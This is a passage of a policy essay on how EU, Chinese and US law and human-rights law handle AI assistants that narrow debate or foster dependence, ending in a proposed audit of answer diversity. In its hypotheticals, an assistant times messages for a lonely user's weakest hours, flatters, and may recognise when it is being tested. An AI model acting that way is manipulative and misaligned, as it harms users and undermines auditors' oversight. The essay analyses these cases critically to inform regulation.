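The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply. The deadline falls in January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), so the extra duties don't yet bind ChatGPT as of early December 2026.

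The designation settled a legal argument about whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it does, because classification should depend on what a service does for its users. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU then, and 159.1 million by the time of the designation.

Four articles matter most for Joan:

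- Article 34 requires the company to assess systemic risks from the design and use of its service, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being.
- Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit.
- Article 40 gives researchers access to data.

These duties apply even when no answer is unlawful, nobody intends to manipulate and no victim can be identified. An omission that affects one town's parking debate would be too small to count as a systemic risk, but the same omission in thousands of towns could affect civic discourse.

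It is less clear which of ChatGPT's answers the duties cover, because ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but they expect this to become clear only as the Commission supervises the service. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. If the Commission took a narrow view, the law could cover an answer based on a web search but not the same answer given without one, even though both would have the same effect on Joan.

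Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Even where both laws apply, the boundary between this ban and the one in the AI Act needs clarification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Do these laws miss cumulative effects?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues in *Cognitive integrity* that EU law is poorly suited to harm that builds up over many interactions. Its main example is notice-and-action, the procedure by which users report a piece of content and the service decides whether to remove it. This works when removing one item ends the harm, but not when the harm comes from a stream of content adjusted to one person over months. CFG illustrates this with Sophie, an invented 14-year-old whose feed keeps showing her posts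 about self-harm, and each one she reports is replaced by another. She also confides in an AI companion that agrees with her. Each law covers part of what happens to her, but no authority is responsible for all of it.

The criticism of notice-and-action applies fully to Joan's case, because she has nothing to report. A regulator could not fix this by deleting answers either, because each answer is accurate and the problem is what they leave out.

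But the DSA also imposes systemic duties, which don't depend on single items. CFG acknowledges that these duties partly fill the gap but criticizes them as weak in practice. The law sets no benchmark for an acceptable effect. If OpenAI found that the effective number of reasons in its answers about local transport had fallen by half, nothing in Article 34 would determine whether that was a serious risk, and the company would make the first assessment itself. According to CFG, civil society groups found that platforms played down risks in their first round of assessments and gave no verifiable data on whether their remedies worked.

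Audits may not correct this. CFG says that auditors check the process and method of a risk assessment and don't evaluate the risks independently. If a company measured only how many answers were false, an auditor could confirm that it had done so properly, and the report wouldn't mention Joan's problem.

Data access is the most promising route, though CFG describes its introduction as slow and contested. Article 40(12) lets researchers get data that is publicly accessible on a service, such as posts on a social network, but people's conversations with an assistant are private. Studies of assistants will therefore depend mainly on Article 40(4), which lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask how often each consideration appears in answers about parking charges, without seeing anyone's conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research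 group AlgorithmWatch is already using this article to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

Two of CFG's criticisms have lost some force since mid-2026. Its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), published that spring, said that the DSA misses standalone chatbots, which is no longer true of ChatGPT's search function. CFG also criticised the division between authorities, which has since narrowed. White & Case explain that the amended AI Act extends the powers of the Commission's AI Office to AI systems that form part of very large search engines. The Commission also supervises those search engines under the DSA, so it now has powers over the same product under both laws. An assistant that has not been designated under the DSA still falls outside its systemic duties, even if its answers are heavily slanted.

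CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) instead recommends broader definitions of manipulation and systemic risk in both laws. The case for broadening the definition of manipulation is strong, because the AI Act's ban requires both a technique and significant harm. For systemic risk, the DSA's term "civic discourse" already seems broad enough to include Joan's town, but the DSA lacks an agreed way to measure the effect and a level at which a company has to act.

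### China's rules on emotional dependence

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft deals more directly than European law with the kind of change Ruth experienced. Providers must not make it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence. They must watch for signs of excessive dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave. The draft also forbids using algorithmic manipulation or misleading information to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Such rules often change between draft and adoption, so a company should check these details against the latest official text.

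A regulator could act on the design of Ruth's assistant without proving that it had injured her. But it would have to show what the designers intended, and a company could say that it only wanted to provide companionship. To monitor for dependence, the provider must also analyse users' emotions, so users lose some privacy. The draft would cover Joan's assistant only if it imitated a personality and interacted with her emotionally. Even then, she would rarely see the two-hour reminder, because her questions take a few minutes each, though their effect builds up over years.

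### State and federal law in the United States

Two early state laws deal with companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, and operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

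California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a general assistant with memory. But Ruth is an adult, knows she is talking to an AI, and isn't suicidal, so her assistant could obey both laws while she loses touch with her friends. Neither law addresses which considerations Joan hears about.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power because it can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This rule could cover Joan's assistant if the company advertised it as giving all sides of an issue while knowing it regularly left one out. The FTC would have to prove what the company promised and that the answers fell short, but not that anyone's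 opinions had changed.

Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under FTC policy since 1980, emotional and other subjective harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A company could also argue that Joan could have avoided the harm by asking another source. The FTC can order companies to provide evidence even when no company has broken a rule. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the harmful effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

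The US Constitution limits what any of these authorities can require. A rule on which views assistants must include would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's output. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage. A duty to measure effects or keep advertising promises would be easier to defend than a duty to be balanced.

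### Freedom of thought

Human-rights law comes closest to protecting the process by which people form beliefs and preferences. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protect freedom of thought. Governments may restrict how people express their beliefs, but the UN Human Rights Committee holds that they may not restrict freedom of thought at all.

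A right protected this strongly has to be defined narrowly, or every advertisement would violate it. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, the special rapporteur Ahmed Shaheed proposed that the right includes not having one's thoughts "impermissibly" altered. It is hard to say which alterations are impermissible, and Ammann and Colburn address this problem with their tests of legitimate and covert influence.

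The European Court of Human Rights faced a version of it in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Greece had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of trying to convert a woman in her home. The Court found that the conviction violated his religious freedom, and distinguished sharing one's faith from improper methods such as putting pressure on people in distress. By that reasoning, answering Joan's questions accurately looks permissible, but timing messages for Ruth's loneliest hours looks more doubtful. The comparison is loose because the Court was protecting a person's right to persuade, which an assistant doesn't have on its own behalf.

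These treaties bind governments, so Joan could not use them to sue the company directly. She could argue that her government had failed to protect her, or bring a claim against the council if the council itself had supplied the assistant. Either would be a new kind of case. The right may have more effect through other laws. The DSA's risk assessments must cover fundamental rights, and the Commission says authorities must interpret the AI Act in light of the Charter. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* proposes writing "cognitive freedom" into the AI Act.

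Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also discuss the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty to link AI governance explicitly to human rights and democracy. They conclude that this convention, the AI Act and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks all still mainly address harm to individuals and specific uses of AI.

### Joan's case under each law

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Does it cover Joan's case? |
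|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Provider or user of the system | Probably not, for lack of significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Contact with an AI system, or AI-made content | Provider or publisher | Only the disclosure that it is an AI |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Model with systemic risk | Model developers that signed | Possibly, if the developer identifies the risk |
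| DSA, Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40 | Designation by the Commission | The designated service | Probably for ChatGPT's search answers from January 2027; unsettled for other chat answers |
| China's draft rules (December 2025) | Human-like personality and emotional interaction | Provider | No, though Ruth's might be |
| New York and California companion laws | Companion chatbot | Operator | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deception, or substantial and unavoidable injury | Any business under the FTC's authority | Only if the company promised balanced answers |
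| Freedom of thought | Impermissible interference with thought | Governments | Untested, and doubtful for accurate answers |

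## Writing rules for the process as well as the output

Under current law, an assistant can give Joan's town two years of accurate answers about parking without anyone having to check what those answers leave out. A rule that changed this would have to specify seven things:

- the process it protects, such as residents' discussion of local transport;
- an indicator that an inspector can measure, such as the number of different reasons in an assistant's answers;
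- a baseline, such as the reasons residents give when they haven't consulted an assistant;
- a trigger, meaning the value of the indicator at which someone has to act;
- a duty-holder, meaning whoever has to act;
- a remedy;
- a date on which the rule ends unless a review supports it.

It is hard to decide who should hold the duty when many systems contribute. Suppose three assistants serve the town equally, and each gives eight reasons for or against the charge equally often. If all three give the same eight, residents hear eight different reasons, but if each gives a different eight, they hear 24. Each provider would find an effective number of 8 in its own audit in both cases, so only an authority that pools the answers can detect the difference. No single provider caused the overlap, and asking the three to agree on who covers what would let a cartel plan the town's debate. Putting the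 duty on a buyer is easier. For example, if the council itself supplies an assistant to residents, a rule can require it to use two suppliers whose answers differ.

### How the main proposals compare

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want to protect institutions. They describe government as a loop in which institutions take in demands from the public, turn them into decisions and explain the results, and they look for points where AI breaks this loop. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) starts from the individual and wants authorities to enforce existing EU laws around one shared standard, "cognitive integrity", the capacity to think and decide on one's own terms. A shared standard would help where each authority sees only part of a problem. But an inspector can't observe whether someone like Ruth thinks on her own terms, and Ruth would say that she does.

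Rules can also have a narrower target, the point at which an AI's answer replaces someone's judgement. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) calls for rules that separate uses in which AI assists from uses in which it becomes the decision procedure. Suppose a council officer has an AI assistant summarise residents' letters about the charge. The summary assists her if she also reads the letters, but it becomes the decision procedure if the council answers only the objections in it, because residents whose objections were left out get no answer. For high-stakes uses, the paper calls for a human reviewer with clear responsibility, and disclosure of what the system did not do, such as check its sources.

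Their reason is that a finished answer lets people skip evaluating it, which they consider harmful even when the answer is right. They also claim that language models can't monitor uncertainty or reason about causes at all. That claim is hard to defend for current models, but the rule doesn't depend on it. An officer who never read the letters can't explain why the council ignored the night staff, however good the summary is. Human review can still be superficial, because people who see a suggestion tend to react to it instead of working out their own view. The rule would have more effect if the officer had to write down the main objections herself before opening the summary.

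Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating institutions with AI agents to produce indicators. A simulation could estimate how many AI-written comments an agency can receive before it can no longer tell what the public wants, or how the range of opinion changes when most people use the same model. They acknowledge that such simulations inherit the biases of the models that run them. A worrying result could therefore justify an investigation, but not a penalty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would test whether a system asks for missing information and declines to answer when it should. Those tests are easier to run on a single product, but they can't detect a population's views becoming more alike.

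Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also propose "Institutional Safety Levels", which tie safeguards to what AI does in a public body. If a court moves from having AI draft research memos to having it recommend bail or sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human sign off and allow appeals. The change of use is a good trigger for these safeguards because an inspector can see when it happens, whereas a slow change in what residents talk about has no clear moment at which to apply them.

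Kolt and colleagues, who draw on the theory of complex systems, want regulators to act early, on incomplete information, and to keep revising what they do. They note that the AI Act and similar frameworks can be amended but don't specify what information should prompt an amendment. They see advantages in this flexibility, since a detailed rule can't anticipate every development. It makes sense for a fault in a trading program, but there is more reason to specify in advance what would prompt a change when the rules concern beliefs, because an official with wide discretion could use it against an assistant whose politics he dislikes.

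Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest training models in groups, in settings where flattery worsens the group's performance and honest disagreement improves it. They also want public bodies to be able to switch between providers' models without rebuilding their systems, and to compare several models' answers to the same question. CETEP puts more weight on researcher access and digital literacy programmes. None of these proposals sets a numerical threshold for when an assistant has narrowed a debate too far.

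### A yearly audit of answer diversity

A rule with such a number might require an independent auditor to choose 50 contested public questions every year and put each one, in 200 wordings, to every assistant above a certain size. For each question, a panel of people who have not consulted an assistant about it would list their reasons for and against. The auditor would then calculate the effective number of reasons in each assistant's answers and in the panel's lists. An assistant would fail a question if its number was below 80% of the panel's.

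The audit covers only contested questions, since residents asking about parking permit eligibility should all get the same answer. Competition may push companies to make their research models more inventive, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this pressure to be weak in government communications and everyday advice, where customers prefer consistency.

The 80% threshold is partly arbitrary. In the Copenhagen study of 27 models, the most varied model reached 84% of the variety of web pages, so 80% looks attainable but demanding. But that study counted claims about broad topics, not reasons for a policy, and no research shows that harm begins at 80%. A provider should therefore have to explain a first failure, but should have to change something only after repeated failures.

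Suppose the panel gives twelve reasons about the parking charge, some more common than others, with an effective number of 10. To pass, the assistant needs an effective number of at least 8. In its answers, 40% of the reasons concern congestion, 30% revenue and 10% buses, and four others make up 5% each. That gives an effective number of 4.7, so the assistant fails.

The provider could fix this by adding the hospital staff and other missing reasons. It could instead have the assistant occasionally mention that "some people believe" parking meters cause headaches, or that the charge is a secret plan to confine residents to their own streets. If six such claims together make up a fifth of all the reasons, the effective number rises to 8.2. The assistant would then pass, even though its answers would be worse and would still leave out the night staff.

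A better audit would count how many of the panel's twelve reasons appear in at least 10% of answers, and require at least nine. The six fringe claims would then add nothing to the score, which would stay at seven. The assistant wouldn't have to give each reason equal space, and it could still call a reason weak.

Someone must also check the facts behind the panel's reasons. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful structure for educational AI, with a "trunk" of consensus and "branches" where experts may differ. Each entry records who contributed it, what evidence supports it and when someone last checked it. In the audit, the claim that the charge would close the railway belongs to the trunk, and the auditor should remove it if it is false. The question of whether it is fair to charge people who have no train belongs to a branch, and no expert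 can remove it. The boundary between trunk and branch will be harder to agree on in politics than in a school subject, so the auditor should publish every removal with the evidence for it.

A provider could still pass by spreading the reasons across users. If every answer gave two of the twelve at random, the pooled answers would cover them all, but only one in six residents would hear about the night staff. The assistant could even give drivers the arguments against the charge and everyone else the arguments for it. The auditor should pose as several kinds of user, follow up with "what else should I consider?", and count the reasons in each conversation as well as in the pool. Since a model may recognise a test, the sample should also include answers given to real users, with their details removed.

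If night staff are 1% of the town, a random panel of 100 residents has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the auditor should recruit directly from the groups a policy affects and let anyone petition to add a reason. Even then, an assistant could reach nine reasons and leave out the night staff, so the auditor should publish the missing reasons along with the score. In Joan's town, publishing them might do more good than the threshold, because a councillor or a local reporter could then raise them.

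More varied answers may not lead to more varied thinking. Before the rule comes up for review, say after three years, providers could give the revised answers to a random half of their users. If those users mention no more considerations of their own than the other half, the rule should end.

### Should a state judge how citizens think?

The audit depends on someone's list of questions and reasons, and a government could abuse both. A ministry might declare its own record uncontested, or fill a panel with its supporters.

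Courts show that a state can regulate how people reach a decision without deciding for them. A judge makes sure that jurors hear both sides and leaves the verdict to them. But a trial has two parties and a defined question, while a public debate has neither, so the power to define the question needs its own check. That power could go to citizens chosen by lottery. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend standing citizens' assemblies on AI, and a requirement that regulators either adopt the assemblies' recommendations or explain publicly why not.

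One cited example comes from Taiwan, where deepfake advertisements of public figures were spreading on social media in 2024. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens chose to regulate actors and behaviour rather than have anyone moderate content. Platforms would be liable for unsolicited deepfakes, unsigned advertisements would need labels, and services that didn't comply would be slowed down. Parliament passed the law with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Other things may have contributed to the fall, and fake endorsements are much easier to target than the omission of a relevant consideration. Still, the case shows that a large random group can write a workable rule without deciding which opinions are acceptable.

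Where courts and the press can't check the government, an official list of reasons would probably do more damage than the omissions it was meant to correct. People there would be better off with several competing assistants, including some from abroad.

### Free expression

A company can object that a rule about which reasons its assistant mentions dictates what the company says. This objection now matters in diplomacy. According to CFG's *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance*, the Trump administration has sanctioned European officials over content moderation and enforcement of the DSA, and the US side calls that enforcement suppression of free speech.

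The audit can partly answer the objection by requiring only measurement and publication. Assistants with a declared point of view, such as those run by a church or a political party, should be exempt, just as nobody expects a party to make its opponents' case in its own leaflets. Companies would still feel some pressure, because they would want a good score and the score would depend on an official list.

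Rules on design can avoid the dispute in some cases. CFG argues that quarrels over content moderation draw attention away from the design features that determine what people see. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from a network of digital rights groups, proposes a "structural fairness duty" in the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. A duty on design could stop Ruth's assistant from timing its messages for her loneliest hours, whatever the messages contain. It would help Joan less, because her assistant's design affects her mainly through what the assistant says, so a rule on the design would also be a rule on speech.

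### Treating ordinary users as impaired

Protecting people from influence can imply that they don't know their own minds. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) argues that institutions do imply this about people who have long or personal conversations with AI, by presuming that they are confused and then treating their protests as further symptoms. Many complaints met this response when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users.

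They also describe how the presumption can produce its own evidence. Warnings make people reluctant to mention such conversations, and designers make long conversations harder to keep up. Fewer people then have or report them, and institutions take this as proof that there was little to lose. Regulators count the harm of too much attachment but not the harm of taking away something that helped. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded to the 2026 version of China's rules on human-like AI by removing their companion functions, which cut millions of users off from their past conversations.

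This criticism applies to some of the reasoning about Ruth. If her regret counts against the assistant but her approval counts for little, she has hardly any way to defend her choice. It is reasonable to discount her approval, because the assistant's influence may have produced it, but that is a stronger reason to study the product than to overrule her. The Centre for Future Generations tries to avoid singling anyone out by treating all users as vulnerable to some degree. This avoids stigmatizing particular groups, but it also gives officials a reason to doubt anyone's account of their own life.

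The objection is much weaker in Joan's case. Even the most competent person can't weigh a fact nobody mentions to her, so a duty to publish omissions implies nothing about Joan's abilities.

Bye and Kuhlmann don't oppose regulation or deny that some companion products exploit people. They want companies to keep a public register of changes to memory, conversation length and model availability, with the evidence for each change. Users would control what the assistant remembers and when a conversation ends, and could challenge a restriction and receive the company's actual reasons. Under this system, Ruth's provider could switch off the night-time messages by default, and she could switch them back on.

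### Acting on weak evidence

Most measured effects of AI on opinion are small, and the evidence for feedback loops is preliminary. Companies can fairly ask why they should change a product before anyone has shown that it does harm.

CFG replies that platforms point to inconclusive research while withholding the records that could settle the question. A simple calculation also supports its point that averages can hide serious harm. Suppose an app leaves 1% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and by the earlier rule of thumb (16/d²) a trial would need 160,000 people in each group to detect it, which only a large provider could manage. But missing data is not evidence of harm either, and a regulator who treats it as such can never be proved wrong. It does justify making the provider collect the data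 and show it to outsiders.

How long a regulator should wait depends on whether the harm compounds. Kolt and colleagues point out that if harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies it, while the burden of acting early only adds up. Suppose a safeguard imposes a burden of 2 points a year and prevents all of a harm that starts at 1 point a year. Over four years the burden totals 8. The harm prevented totals 4 if it stays level, which doesn't justify the safeguard, but 15 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) if it doubles every year, which does. The safeguard breaks even at a 36% chance of doubling (4/11). Nobody can yet say whether the chance is above or below that for harm to shared beliefs. A duty to measure is therefore easier to justify than a duty to redesign, and the measurements would help to estimate the chance.

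Requiring full proof slows regulators down. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, notes that proving manipulation in court takes years, while companies add new features faster than regulators can deal with the old ones.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends letting groups sue for compensation using population-level evidence when no individual can prove causation. Suppose 3% of people who use a certain feature lose most of their friendships in a year, compared with 2% of similar people who don't use it. The feature accounts for a third of the cases among its users, but nobody can tell which ones. A court could award each affected user a third of the full damages. This would be fair only if the comparison came from a randomised trial or something nearly as good. The approach wouldn't help Joan, who has no loss that a court could price.

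### Regulators who use the same assistants

The officials who write these rules, and the voters who judge them, use AI too. The GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* explains that the lab has adopted an internal policy on its own AI use because it fears that daily use can gradually weaken the judgement its work depends on. The same effect across a whole society could weaken the institutions that should respond to AI, as discussed earlier.

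AI may have influenced the people who want a rule, but it may also have influenced those who are content without one, so this possibility doesn't favour either side. It is a reason to prefer rules that work even when the people applying them have blind spots. Panel members should list their reasons before using an assistant. Human coders should check a sample of the audit, because a model that grades the answers may miss the same things as the assistants. A regulator could also have two teams prepare the same decision, one with AI and one without, and compare what each considered.

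### Content, procedure, access and choice

| Kind of rule | Example | Objections it mostly avoids | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Answers must cover nine of the panel's twelve reasons | Treating users as impaired | The state influences what assistants say |
| Procedure | An officer lists the objections to a policy before opening an AI summary | Free expression, treating users as impaired | It applies to institutions, not to private use |
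| Access | Approved researchers can examine answers and run trials | State judgement of beliefs, free expression, weak evidence | It changes nothing unless someone acts on the findings |
| Choice | Users can take their history to a rival assistant | State judgement of beliefs, free expression, treating users as impaired | Rivals may give similar answers, or flatter more |

Access rules should come first, because they withstand most of the objections and produce the evidence needed for the other rules. Procedural rules can start at the same time in councils, courts and agencies, which already have to give reasons for their decisions. The case for a content rule is weakest when it covers every private assistant, and stronger when a public body pays for the assistant, since residents can hold a council responsible for what its own service leaves out.

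Rules that give people a choice of provider should also let them take their documents to a new assistant without the old one's profile of them. If Joan transfers her whole history, the new assistant will learn that she thinks about transport in terms of congestion, and it may answer accordingly.
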